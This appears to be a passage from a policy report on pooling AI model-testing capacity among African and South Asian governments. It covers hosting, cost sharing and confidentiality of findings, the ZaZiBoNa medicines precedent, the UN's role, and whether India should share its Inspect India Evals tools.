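Several governments will want to host the laboratory because the host country gets jobs, prestige and easy access to the experts. Cape Town has the existing hub, Kigali has Smart Africa, and Nairobi has the company laboratories and a seat in the International Network. Okolo and Raji suggest Nairobi as a hub because it is an emerging centre of AI talent, but their chapter's list of such cities includes Johannesburg and Lagos and omits Nairobi.

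The host country also has power over the laboratory because it issues work permits and can retaliate against staff who publish findings critical of its ministries. A laboratory at a university may be more independent than one in a government agency, but it would have less authority to ask a ministry for records. Members could reduce the host country's power by putting the laboratory in one country and its director's home institution in another, though this would make daily management harder.

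#### Uneven payment

If the five countries split the shared costs equally, each pays $274,000. If two of them stop paying, the laboratory loses $548,000, roughly the salaries of nine of its 12 engineers. The three remaining members could cover the gap and still spend less than they would alone, but engineers may leave before the finance ministries reach an agreement.

Charging richer members more seems fairer, but a country that pays more than about 45 percent of the shared costs would spend less by building its own technical team. This makes it hard to keep one large economy in a pool of small ones, unless it also wants influence or goodwill.

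#### Secrets between members

A health ministry may not want its neighbours to know that its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Members of a shared institute could agree to send results about a government's own system to that government first, and to report weaknesses in a commercial model to every member and the developer. They would still face difficult cases, such as a model that helps people forge Ugandan identity cards, where Uganda has a good reason to keep the method secret even though Kenya has a good reason to know about the problem.

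Segun and colleagues also want a system that detects deepfakes and coordinated disinformation across social media, messaging and radio in real time. It could help prevent violence, but they warn that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition, and they describe activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. A government that controlled the system could label its critics' messages as disinformation. It would be safer to keep the system out of a laboratory that governments run, or at least to let outsiders inspect what it flags.

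#### Slow decisions

In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new medicines together without a treaty or headquarters, in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. One country's experts assess a medicine and another's check their work. The regulators then agree on a recommendation, but each country decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. More countries in southern Africa later joined. Some national decisions have lagged behind the joint recommendations because no country has to follow them.

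The African Union took a more formal route, adopting a treaty to create an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2. The treaty came into force in November 2021, without South Africa or Nigeria. The Union chose Rwanda as host in 2022, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025, six years after the treaty.

A new pool for AI testing should start by copying ZaZiBoNa, the scheme through which the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began sharing assessments. Kenya could lead a test in Kiswahili and Tanzania could check it, under a short agreement between their national teams. The four regulators already employed people who could assess a medicine, but few African governments employ anyone who can test a model, so each country would need at least a small team before it had any work to share. AI models also change faster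 than the evidence on a medicine, so members would need to agree in advance how soon to repeat a test.

### What the United Nations offers

The UN offers governments a place to talk and a scientific panel, but no testing laboratory. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue can't bind governments or fund their institutes, although Kirti Vardhan Singh, the Indian minister who spoke there about capacity gaps in the Global South, called it a "deciding forum", according to the news agency IANS. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can summarise research for countries without many experts, but it won't advise a buyer such as Kenya's health ministry on which chatbot to choose.

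The UN could still improve the evidence that small countries get from others. The Global Center on AI Governance, which helps lead the Cape Town hub, asks for two things in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*: evidence of how AI performs on tests that fit local conditions, and procedures for withdrawing AI tools that fail to respect people's rights. A UN agency that funds a ministry's AI system could require both in the contract without waiting for the next Dialogue.

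The main gap is funding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a global fund for AI capacity, which would depend on voluntary contributions from governments and companies. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argues that global governance alone is not enough and that African countries need stronger regional and national responses. The costs above support this argument, because a reviewer trained on a UN course still needs an employer for the next five years.

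### Should India join, host or lend?

India has little financial reason to join a South Asian pool. It has about four-fifths of the region's economic output, so a fee based on output would charge it about 80 percent of the shared costs. In the example above, that comes to $1.1 million a year for technical work that India could do alone for $610,000. India would do better to seek membership of the International Network for access to experienced colleagues.

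Hosting a regional institute would give India influence, but the politics are difficult. SAARC, the South Asian regional organisation, has not held a summit since 2014, largely because of tension between India and Pakistan. Smaller neighbours might also see an institute in Delhi as an Indian agency rather than a shared one. And India has yet to formally set up its own institute. Negotiating with seven other governments would delay that further.

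Lending tools is cheaper and can start with one willing country. India did something similar in 2017, when it launched a communications satellite at its own expense and offered capacity on it to its neighbours. Pakistan declined, and the project went ahead without it.

The technology ministry's *Inspect India Evals* includes exam questions in Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which are official languages in Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Bangladesh could keep the software, replace the questions about Aadhaar with ones about its own identity cards, and ask local doctors to check the health questions. Aggarwal and colleagues' catalogue of AI failures in lending could also help Bangladesh's microfinance regulator decide what to test first.

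Hiring two Indian engineers at industry salaries to support foreign users would cost ₹1.6 crore a year. Visits and training would add ₹0.4 crore, bringing the total to ₹2 crore (about $235,000), or 8 percent of the budget of the 30-person institute with industry salaries. In return, India would get corrections from Bengali, Nepali and Tamil speakers abroad, and possibly allies when it proposes a test as an international standard.

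India has to improve the tools before it shares them, since the first trial of *Inspect India Evals* was too small to compare models reliably. A neighbouring country that chose a medical chatbot based on such a trial could harm its patients and would have little reason to trust India's next test. Neighbours should also be free to change the code and publish their own results, including ones that embarrass an Indian company.
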